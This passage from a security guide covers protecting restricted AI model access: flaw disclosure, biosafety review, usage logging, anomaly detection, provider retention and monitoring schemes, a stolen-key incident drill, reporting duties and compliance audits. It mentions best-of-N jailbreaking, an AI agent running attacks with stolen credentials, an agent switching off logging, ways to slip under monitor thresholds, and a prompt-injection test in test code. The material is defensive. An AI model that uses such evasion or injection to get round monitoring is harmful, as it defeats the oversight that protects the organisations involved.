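The supplier deletes a working exploit once tests confirm that the flaw is fixed. It deletes the other details after publication, when nearly all customers have updated, but keeps a test that would detect the flaw if it came back.

The supplier can keep a record of what it knew without keeping the details. Anthropic, for example, publishes a *hash* of each finding, a fingerprint calculated from the text. Nobody can read the finding from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. If the supplier does this for short descriptions, it should add a random number to each before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the wording and check the guess against the hash.

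### How biological designs differ

The procedure for software assumes that someone can fix the flaw. If the laboratory's model produced a design for a more dangerous pathogen, there might be nothing to fix. A vaccine or treatment could take years, if one were possible at all.

| | Software flaw | Dangerous biological design |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming it | Run it on an isolated test machine | Don't make it, because that could create the danger |
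| Whom to tell first | The software's maker | The laboratory's biosafety lead, who contacts the authorities if necessary |
| Publication | After a repair or a deadline | No automatic deadline |
| Deletion | After users have updated | As soon as the laboratory has no approved need for it |

A researcher who sees such an output stops work on it, doesn't forward it, and phones the biosafety lead. The lead and one other qualified person decide whether to delete the output or keep it encrypted on a machine with no network connection. Before deleting anything, they check whether the law or the provider's terms require them to report or preserve it. If outsiders could use the information for defence, the two reviewers first give them a general description. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, may need to know what kind of sequence to look for, but not how to improve it.

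Most of the laboratory's results will be harmless, and treating them all as dangerous would bring its research to a halt. If 25 researchers each produce 20 results a week, a ten-minute review of every result would take 83 hours a week. The laboratory reviews only results that meet a short list of criteria, such as whether they could help a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection. If 2% of results meet the criteria, the reviews take less than two hours a week. The list will miss dangers that nobody anticipated, so researchers should also be able to refer anything that worries them for review.

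## Detecting stolen or misused access and responding to it

A thief who has the supplier's API key or an engineer's open session passes the provider's access check. The supplier can recognise the theft only from what the thief does next. The supplier therefore needs records of how people and programs use the model, a way to spot unusual use, and a rehearsed procedure for cutting off access.

### What to record

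| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account or key (an identifier, never the key itself) | Whose access someone used | Who was at the keyboard |
| Date and time | A scanner that runs outside its schedule | A thief who keeps office hours |
| Network address and device | Requests from a machine the supplier doesn't own | Malware on an engineer's own laptop |
| Model and project | Attempts to use a model the task doesn't need | Misuse of the permitted model |
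| Number of requests, amount of text and cost | Resale, or copying in bulk | A few harmful requests |
| An agent's tool calls | An attempt to open the full flaw list | Harmful text written without a tool |
| Prompts and outputs | The purpose of the work, and what a thief obtained | Intent, when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing |
| Administrators' changes | New keys, new members, monitoring switched off | Changes on systems that keep no log |

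Prompts and outputs reveal the most about misuse, but they also describe unrepaired flaws, so a full log would duplicate the information in the flaw list. The supplier therefore keeps two logs. The first contains everything except prompts and outputs. The auditor can search it, and the supplier keeps it for a year. The second contains the prompts and outputs, encrypted. The supplier keeps it for 90 days to cover the whole life of an access key, which is replaced every 90 days. Two people must agree to open it.

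Storing the logs is cheap. If the three pipelines together send 12,000 requests a day, and each request and its answer total 50 kilobytes, 90 days of text takes up 54 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, that costs about a dollar a month. Most of the expense is the time people spend guarding and examining the logs.

### Keeping logs out of reach

An intruder or dishonest administrator who can edit the logs can remove the evidence. The supplier therefore sends each record immediately to a separate cloud account, where no one can change or delete it until its retention period ends. Administrators of the model's workspace have no access to that account.

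The gateway or the provider should log an AI agent's actions, because an agent that kept its own log could leave something out or describe it wrongly. The agent also should not have permission to switch logging off, since it might do so for an innocent reason, such as an engineer asking it to make a slow scanner faster.

Logging software can make tampering detectable by adding to each record a hash of the one before. If someone later removes or alters a record, the hashes after it no longer match. The supplier sends the latest hash to its outside lawyer every day, so an intruder can't recalculate the whole chain undetected. It also sets an alert for missing records, because an intruder may stop the log before doing anything else. These measures don't detect records that were already false when the software created them.

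### Detecting unusual use

Volume alerts work well against thieves who make many requests. Suppose the billing scanner sends an average of 4,000 requests a night, with a standard deviation of 500, and the supplier sets an alert at 5,500. If the nightly totals are normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every two years. But a thief who adds 1,000 requests a night triggers the alert only about one night in six.

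Time and location are better clues to misuse for a pipeline than for an engineer, because a pipeline has a fixed schedule and usually a fixed address. If the billing scanner runs only between 2 and 5 am, a single request at 9 pm is suspicious. Engineers travel and work late, so the same rules would produce many false alarms about them. The supplier can instead send each named user a short daily summary of their own use. An engineer who reads that she sent 60 requests at midnight will know whether she did. These summaries catch stolen sessions, but not insiders who misuse their own access.

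Software can also compare the content of requests with the user's assigned task. If an engineer is assigned to the billing product and someone uses her account to ask about a hospital's remote-access system, the auditor can ask her about that request. This check works only if the supplier has recorded a narrow purpose for each user.

A supplier with a gateway can compare the gateway's request count with the provider's bill. If the gateway recorded 4,000 requests and the provider charged for 4,310, someone probably sent the other 310 directly to the provider, using a stolen copy of the real key. The comparison takes a few lines of code, and a thief cannot avoid it by imitating normal prompts.

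The first sign of stolen or misused access sometimes comes from outside the organisation. Anthropic, for example, pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so the supplier should give its provider a contact who answers at weekends.

### Why misuse can look normal

Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be routine research, but together they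 suggest a planned break-in.

Some attacks also depend on repetition, such as *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. Monitoring software that examines each request separately and then discards it cannot count the attempts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

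Software that analyses many requests together can still miss a patient attacker. For example, if it raises an alert after ten suspicious requests within 30 days, an attacker who sends one every four days will never trigger it, because they make at most eight in that time. Spacing out the requests does at least slow the attacker down.

Restricted models make detection harder still, because an alert for every request about exploits would go off all day at a penetration-testing firm.

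### Who holds the evidence

If a thief uses the supplier's API key from another computer, the requests go straight to the provider. The supplier's logs will not contain those prompts, although its bill will show the cost. Finding out later what the thief obtained therefore depends on what data the provider keeps.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs are | Who can examine flagged content |
|---|---|---|
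| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | Anthropic's systems, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Claude Fable models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud, for up to 30 days | Amazon's reviewers |
| OpenAI's default for API customers | OpenAI's systems, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Zero data retention alone | Nowhere, unless the customer keeps its own copy | Nobody at the provider |
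| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on | The customer's cloud account | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |

The supplier should find out before an incident which row applies to it, because the row determines whom to call. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, holds the data on Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A Bedrock customer that called Anthropic for a thief's prompts would therefore lose time.

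A 30-day retention period may also be too short. If a thief uses a key for 45 days before anyone notices, the provider may already have deleted the first 15 days of prompts. As soon as the supplier suspects a theft, it should ask the provider to preserve the data.

#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced its data retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Customers that had zero data retention had to give it up in any workspace where they wanted to use those models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its staff cannot normally read the conversations. Reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and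 Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

Many customers with confidential data objected. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If Anthropic stored such data, these companies might have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

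Stored data can also reach people neither side intended, through theft or a court order. In the *New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

Securosis, a security analysis firm, objected that customers who wanted the new models on Bedrock had to let their data leave Amazon's security boundary. AWS now stores and reviews the data itself. InfoQ (2026) described a way to limit the data-sharing setting to accounts with an approved use. AWS also lets customers set retention for a single project, so the supplier can allow it only for the billing scanner.

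### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which is meant to provide monitoring across many requests without Anthropic holding the data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
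2. Automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's staff examine the underlying conversations and decide what to do.

The customer turns on three settings separately: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. With fully automated review, no Anthropic employee reads the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

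EFS should help if a key is stolen, because the supplier's own storage would hold the thief's prompts along with everyone else's. The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers, so the supplier can send them to the system that collects its other security alerts without spreading details of its flaws. The supplier also needs someone to read the alerts day and night.

Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that EFS had entered public beta. It is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's Foundry will follow. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

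Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention until they can move to EFS. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic keeps data to monitor activity across requests. The exemption largely suspends that monitoring, although filters still check each request. Anthropic lists the exemption only for Fable, so organisations with Mythos should assume that the 30-day retention rule applies.

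### Private Safety Processing

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, when Anthropic still required business customers to accept data retention. In the zero-retention version, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores it encrypted with the customer's keys.

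The main difference from EFS is what the provider learns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to restrict the customer without reading a prompt. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the conversation in an appeal.

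OpenAI now lists the system among its settings for API customers. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models if needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its software flags. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to honest customers but also warns anyone who is misusing the models.

### How well the two systems work

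Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and as of early September neither company had published an independent audit. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers. Many of them praised it, but their comments were about who controls the data and aren't evidence that the system detects thieves. Anthropic hasn't published how much past traffic the software examines, so outsiders can't work out how slowly an attacker would need to proceed to avoid detection.

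Customers also have to trust the software that reads their data. It must decrypt prompts to analyse them, wherever they are stored, so a system can read them even if the supplier promises that no employee can. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who considers OpenAI's design feasible but thinks it will be hard to verify. Gogia also argues that zero retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer. The supplier should therefore keep its own logs whichever system it uses.

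### When the customer reviews its own alerts

A customer that receives the alerts can also ignore or hide them. An intruder who controls the supplier's cloud account could learn from the alerts that the software has detected the attack, then delete them. An insider on the security team could close an alert about their own work, much as Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own theft at Trenchant. An honest company might hesitate to tell the provider because it could lose its access and, under OpenAI's Daybreak terms, face uncapped liability.

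The supplier can reduce the first two risks by sending every alert to both the on-call engineer and the auditor, and storing alerts in a different account from the one that runs the pipelines. If the whole company is complicit, neither measure helps, and only the provider or another outsider can act.

OpenAI's design handles this problem better, because a customer cannot hide the existence of an alert from OpenAI. But if the customer is approved for attack work, the category of an alert is weak evidence of misuse. An alert for "exploit development" at a penetration-testing firm could result from a crime or from routine work. An alert for stolen credentials would be more informative.

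Providers could also require a reply to each serious alert within a fixed time and pause access if none comes. AWS already does something similar on Bedrock, where it emails the account's contact address about suspected violations and may suspend customers that do not respond. The provider should check that this address reaches the customer's security team rather than a former employee's inbox. If the customer and provider disagree about an alert, an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could read the conversation.

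There are good reasons to let customers review their own prompts. Their staff know which engineer has which assignment, and often have the clearance to see the material. Review by the provider would also expose the secrets of many honest customers to more people in order to catch a few dishonest ones. Customer review seems a reasonable compromise for models that anyone can buy, but a single complicit customer could do much more harm with a restricted model. The provider should at least learn of any serious alert and whether the customer has resolved it, which it can do without seeing any prompts.

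### A key stolen on a Friday night

Suppose the supplier has not finished its gateway, and the billing scanner still holds a fixed API key. The scanner runs at 2 am every night and costs $80 per run, with a daily spending cap of $200. Every hour, a program compares the provider's usage figures with the scanner's schedule.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 21:10 | A tampered software package copies the key, and a thief starts using it |
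| 22:00 | The program finds 900 requests from a scanner that should be idle. It disables the key and calls the on-call engineer |
| 22:15 | The engineer tries the old key and confirms that the provider refuses it |
| 22:30 | She disconnects the scanner's machine from the network, leaves it switched on and copies the logs |
| 22:40 | The head of product security reports the theft to the provider and asks it to preserve the thief's requests |
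| Saturday 10:00 | Two engineers go through what the thief asked and received |
| Saturday 14:00 | They find the tampered package, check the other pipelines and start replacing credentials |
| Sunday 16:00 | The head of product security approves a new key, and the scanner restarts on a rebuilt machine |

At two cents a request, the thief spends about $24 before the key stops working, enough for about five useful results if each costs $5. If nobody checked until 9 am on Monday, the thief could spend about $420 and get 84 useful results without exceeding the daily cap.

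#### Cancel access first

The program disables the key before anyone has confirmed the theft, because a false alarm interrupts only one night's scan. The supplier also doesn't need anyone to watch a screen all night. For a named user, the software can end the session and make the user sign in again with a hardware key, which takes about 15 seconds. The engineer must end sessions with the provider as well as in the supplier's own login system.

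She disables the key but doesn't delete the project, since deleting it might remove the usage records. She then tests the key, because the change may not take effect for several minutes.

If the suspect is an administrator, the supplier first secures the logs, then removes all the administrator's access at once. Cutting off only their model access would warn them while they could still change other systems.

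#### Preserve the records and tell the provider

The engineer leaves the machine on because its memory may show which program copied the key. She copies the logs to storage that the machine cannot write to, and records the time of each step she takes.

The first report to the provider can be short. It gives the key's identifier, the suspected time of the theft, what the supplier has cancelled and a telephone number. The head of product security should send it without waiting for a full explanation, which may take days. The supplier also keeps the provider's emergency contact on paper, in case the theft involves the supplier's email.

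#### Find out what the thief obtained

If the provider has the thief's prompts, or the supplier's EFS storage does, the engineers sort them by target. The supplier must urgently repair any flaws the thief found in the billing product. If the thief found flaws in another company's software, somebody must warn that company, and the supplier should agree with the provider on who will do it.

If nobody kept the prompts, the supplier has to assume the worst that the thief could have done with 1,200 requests to the model that answered them. The engineers should also check whether the thief used the same machine to reach the billing code or the flaw list, because copying those would not show up in the model's usage records.

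#### Replace credentials and restore access

The supplier replaces every credential that the machine could read, including those for the code store and the tool server. It does this on a rebuilt machine so that the tampered package cannot read the new credentials. If the other two pipelines use the same package, the supplier treats their keys as stolen too.

Restoring access requires both the engineer, who explains how the thief got in and what has changed, and the head of product security, who approves the new key. For the first week, the scanner has a daily spending cap of $100, and someone checks its usage every morning. If the engineers can't explain the theft by Sunday, the scanner stays off, and the supplier can use a less capable public model in the meantime.

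Rehearsing this twice a year, with four people for three hours each time, takes 24 person-hours a year. At least one rehearsal should start outside office hours, because it can reveal that the only administrator with the right permission is unreachable then.

### Whom to notify, and when

The supplier may have several reporting duties at once, with different triggers and deadlines.

| Who must hear | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
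|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, under the Daybreak terms | Reasonable suspicion of unauthorised use | Immediately |
| OpenAI, under the biology programme | Suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of terms | 24 hours |
| Authorities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product sold in the EU, or a severe incident affects the product's security | First warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
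| Data-protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| Investors, for companies listed in the United States | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days after that decision |
| The supplier's own customers | Whatever their contracts specify | Often one to three days |

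None of the laws in the table applies merely because a thief used an AI model. If the thief on Friday night found only flaws in somebody else's software, the supplier might have to report only to its provider. If the thief also copied the list of unrepaired flaws in the supplier's own products, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report severe incidents could apply. That duty took effect on 11 September 2026, so authorities have had little time to show how they interpret it.

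If the supplier becomes aware of the theft at 22:15 on Friday, a 24-hour deadline ends at 22:15 on Saturday and a 72-hour deadline at 22:15 on Monday. A supplier whose lawyer is unavailable until Monday morning would miss the first and have about 13 hours left for the second. The supplier therefore needs a lawyer it can call at the weekend, and draft reports that someone can complete in half an hour. The lawyer should also track changes to the deadlines. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours.

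Customers need different information than regulators do. If the thief has details of five flaws in the billing product, the 900 customers can't act on a general warning about "a security incident". The supplier should tell them how to reduce the risk immediately, such as by switching off an affected feature, and when to expect the repair. It should leave out the technical details, because other attackers will read the warning too.

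## Checking that the controls work

Security controls can fail without anyone noticing, as the IRS's notices about withdrawn access did, so the supplier has to check its own controls regularly. Its provider may also want proof that they work.

### Four kinds of proof

Suppose the supplier tells its provider that it removes a departing employee's access within one working day. The supplier could sign an attestation saying so, or hand over documents such as the written procedure and the records of recent departures. It could pay an independent auditor to compare personnel records with account records. It could also run a live test by entering an invented employee's departure in the personnel system and timing how long that employee's account keeps working.

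| Proof | What it can miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Failures that the person who signs doesn't know about or would rather not mention | The supplier, in a few hours of a manager's time |
| Documents | A procedure that nobody follows, or records that the supplier left out | The supplier gathers them, perhaps a week's work, and the provider pays someone to read them |
| Independent audit | Failures outside the auditor's sample, or after the visit | The supplier, often tens of thousands of dollars |
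| Live test | Any weakness the tester didn't try | The supplier, except for the few settings that a provider can test from its own side |

An auditor's sample can easily miss an occasional failure. If a supplier is late removing access for one leaver in ten, an auditor who checks ten leavers has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding nothing wrong. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them.

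Attestation has a poor record in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes how the US health department at first relied mainly on health-care organisations to assess their own protection of patients' records. When the department began to audit a sample, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

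Technical tests can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards must pass automated scans of their networks, but independent researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws. As a result, companies with serious unfixed flaws sometimes received certificates.

### Self-assessment by US defence contractors

The Pentagon requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a general list of security requirements. For years, the Pentagon relied largely on contractors' own statements that they complied.

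The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) assessed nine contractors and found problems with multi-factor authentication, weak passwords, unrepaired flaws and access that didn't match people's duties. The nine came from a sample of 26, selected from 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. The other 17 were irrelevant, for example because their contracts had expired. The offices that awarded the contracts had no process for checking security beforehand, and didn't always know which contractors held sensitive information.

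Nine contractors are too few to show how common these failures were, and the auditors didn't choose them as a statistical sample. The auditors also counted 248 security incidents that 126 contractors had reported in just over three years. Better compliance wouldn't have prevented all of these, because they included stolen laptops and accidental disclosures. The audit still showed that the Pentagon couldn't rely on a contractor's statement, even about measures as basic as multi-factor authentication.

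A September 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify compliance, but according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), it covered only new contracts and extensions. The Pentagon also developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose second phase would have required many contractors to have an independent assessment from 10 November 2026.

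That phase did not start on time. Wakeman (2026) reported on 13 July that the Pentagon would keep self-assessments but not introduce the planned requirement for third-party certificates (*Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Singsit (2026) reports that the decision followed concerns about the burden on small contractors (*US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). The security requirements still apply (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

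Cost was a large part of that burden. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that a small contractor would spend about $105,000 over three years on third-party certification, compared with about $37,000 on self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures.

There was also a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were only around 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands to reduce waiting times and fees.

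Many contractors have continued their CMMC work despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it. Two other surveys suggest that contractors' confidence is a poor guide to their compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that contractors had become more confident while their ability to produce evidence lagged. Companies with a commercial interest in compliance work ran all three surveys.

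Providers of restricted models could face the same problem. They have good reason to distrust attestation, but if they demanded a full audit from every customer, small customers might be unable to afford one or find an auditor.

### Standards written for AI

An auditor also needs a standard to compare the organisation with. Three bodies have written, or are writing, standards that distinguish organisations that use AI from those that develop it.

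| Standard | Status | What it asks of users | What it asks of developers or providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, guidelines for AI customers | Version 1.1, released 22 June 2026 | Review the provider's audits, follow up serious findings, and record how the organisation has configured the service | Commission audits of their own systems and correct the faults |
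| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary, published 31 January 2025, and the basis of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body | Assess suppliers, control access, test before deployment, rehearse an incident plan and log use | Document training data, limit how fast outsiders can query a model, and supply security updates |
| NIST's control overlays for AI systems | In development | Nothing final, but four of the five planned overlays cover kinds of AI system that organisations use | One planned overlay is for developers |

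#### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is the easiest of the three to turn into a checklist. It has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that only uses someone else's AI is likely to count as a "System Operator". The supplier is therefore responsible for keeping an inventory, limiting what its billing agent can do in other systems, and logging what users do. The Code recommends, but does not require, that it use independent security testers.

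The biology laboratory would also be a "Developer", because it has adapted a model. But the code isn't designed for academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them. The laboratory might argue that this exempts it, even though a thief could do as much harm with a research model as with any other.

ETSI published its version as a technical specification (TS 104 223) in April 2025 and has since made it a European Standard (EN 304 223). A customer that claims to meet "the ETSI standard" should say which document and version it means.

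The UK code rarely sets numerical requirements. For example, it requires organisations to have a tested incident plan, but doesn't say how quickly they must be able to cancel a stolen key. A company that takes ten minutes and one that takes two days could both comply.

#### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is broader, with 18 areas of control, but much of its advice on audits concerns the cloud provider. One control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and the matching guideline for customers is to read the provider's assessment and look for gaps. As a customer, the supplier could follow this guideline without ever being audited itself. To use the matrix as proof of its own security, the supplier should ask the auditor to test the controls on its own staff, accounts and keys.

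#### NIST's overlays

NIST publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An *overlay* selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

NIST is starting with overlays for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. These are of little use to a company with a code-writing model. In January, NIST issued its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) to collect comments before the first public draft. No draft of any overlay appears to have followed by early December. Even when the overlays are final, organisations will be free to adopt "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like, in NIST's words. A customer that says it follows them will therefore have to list which controls it adopted.

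For now, the supplier can use the UK code to check that it hasn't missed a subject, and SP 800-171 for ordinary controls such as passwords and access rights. Neither document specifies how fast the supplier's controls must work, so it has to set those targets itself.

### Who could check thousands of user organisations

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security at chemical plants, power companies, nuclear reactors, defence contractors, cloud services, health-care organisations and businesses that take card payments. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that an effective compliance regime needs four elements:

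- leadership with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it

A regime can fail if any one of these is weak. For example, the US health-privacy regime covers more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and reported breaches rose.

Restricted-model programmes already have strong enforcement, because a provider can withdraw access. Their main weakness is verification, since providers can observe little of what happens inside a customer's organisation.

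RAND's four models for AI security apply to developers. According to the study, there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could deal closely with each one. There are far more user organisations, and most do not train AI models.

| RAND's model | How it would work for developers | Could it cover thousands of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law, inspections, government penetration tests and fines | Only with a very large inspectorate. It also sets duties by the computing power used in training, which says nothing about a user |
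| Authorisation for federal use | An outside assessor checks developers before agencies may use their models | Partly, but it would miss users with no government business |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium sets standards, outside auditors check members, and a public register lists those that pass | Yes, if providers required the certificate and reserved full audits for the riskiest users |
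| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, and the government shares intelligence and expertise | Yes, but nobody would check them against a common standard |

Industry-led certification looks the most practical for user organisations. RAND rates likely compliance as only medium to low, because developers would have little incentive to join. User organisations would have a much stronger incentive if they needed a certificate to get a restricted model. One certificate could also satisfy several providers, so organisations would not have to repeat the same audit.

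Finding enough assessors would still be a problem. If an audit took two people a week, or ten person-days, and each assessor worked 200 days a year, annual audits of 5,000 organisations would need 250 assessors. If 200,000 organisations had access, which is within the range Anthropic expects to need advanced cyber capabilities, annual audits would need 10,000 assessors. Auditing only the riskiest tenth each year would reduce these numbers to 25 and 1,000.

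A provider could require annual audits only from organisations with the most dangerous models or many dependent customers. The others would submit results from a standard set of live tests, and an auditor would visit a few of them at random. Government inspection may be justified for organisations that hold dangerous model weights, because withdrawing their access would not recover the file. There are also far fewer of these organisations.

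A drawback of industry control is that providers compete for customers and might agree on an easy standard. An outside body could reduce this risk by publishing the tests and the failure rates. There is also little evidence about which arrangement works best. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the strongest security because organisations publish little data about their performance.

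### Ten tests for the supplier

The supplier can run the following tests without waiting for a certification scheme. Pass marks labelled "suggested" are reasonable targets for this example and don't come from a provider or a published standard.

| Test | Pass mark | Where the mark comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter an invented leaver in the personnel system | The person's sign-in, open sessions and keys all stop working within one day | Suggested. Australian government bodies must remove access the same day |
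| 2. Add an unapproved test user to the model's workspace | The weekly comparison finds the account within seven days | Suggested |
| 3. Cancel all the pipelines' keys, then try to use them | The provider refuses every key within one hour | Suggested |
| 4. Try to sign in to five named users' accounts with a password, a texted code and a phone prompt | All 15 attempts fail | Suggested, following OpenAI's stricter sign-in rules for individual members |
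| 5. Telephone the help desk as an engineer who has lost both security keys | The help desk starts the recovery procedure and registers no key during the call | Suggested |
| 6. From a researcher's test account, try to open another product's code, create an API key and export a dummy flaw list alone | All three attempts fail | Suggested, as a test of least privilege |
| 7. Send 50 harmless requests with the billing scanner's key at 9 pm | The key stops working, and the on-call engineer knows about it, within 90 minutes | Suggested |
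| 8. Hide a comment in test code that tells the billing agent to send a dummy file to an outside address | Nothing leaves the network in 20 attempts | Suggested |
| 9. Choose a request from 60 days ago, and ask an administrator to try to delete its log record | The auditor identifies the account and the assigned task within an hour, and the deletion fails | The UK code requires logs. The other marks are suggested |
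| 10. Announce an invented key theft on a Saturday | A colleague playing the provider receives a usable first report within four hours | Suggested. OpenAI's biology programme allows 24 hours |

Where possible, each test should be run by someone who does not operate the control. The auditor can choose the dates and tell one senior manager, so that nobody mistakes the test for a real attack. The supplier should use dummy data throughout, and run the third test on a night when it can do without a scan.

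A full round of tests might take 30 hours of staff time. At $100 an hour, four rounds a year would cost about $12,000, while the Pentagon estimates that third-party certification costs roughly $35,000 a year. The tests cover much less than an assessment against SP 800-171, so they aren't a substitute for an audit.

A control can pass a single test by luck, especially when the result depends on a person. If the help desk would give in to 30% of convincing callers, it would pass three tests in a row about a third of the time, but its chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row would be about 1%. The fifth test takes only ten minutes, so the supplier runs it every month, with different callers and stories.

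The supplier keeps the date, result and evidence for each test, and attaches a summary to its next attestation. It should decide in advance what happens after a failure. If a leaver's account or a cancelled key still works, an administrator disables it that day and looks for others like it. For less urgent failures, such as a slow search of the logs, the supplier names an owner and repeats the test within 30 days.

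A failed test may also mean that something the supplier told its provider is no longer true. Under the Daybreak terms, the supplier must then correct the statement, which could discourage it from testing at all. Mitch and colleagues found that other industries' regimes usually let organisations fix a problem before punishing them, and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful failures. Providers could encourage honest testing by publishing a similar policy. They would still need to suspend access immediately if a failure left a restricted model open to someone they had not approved.
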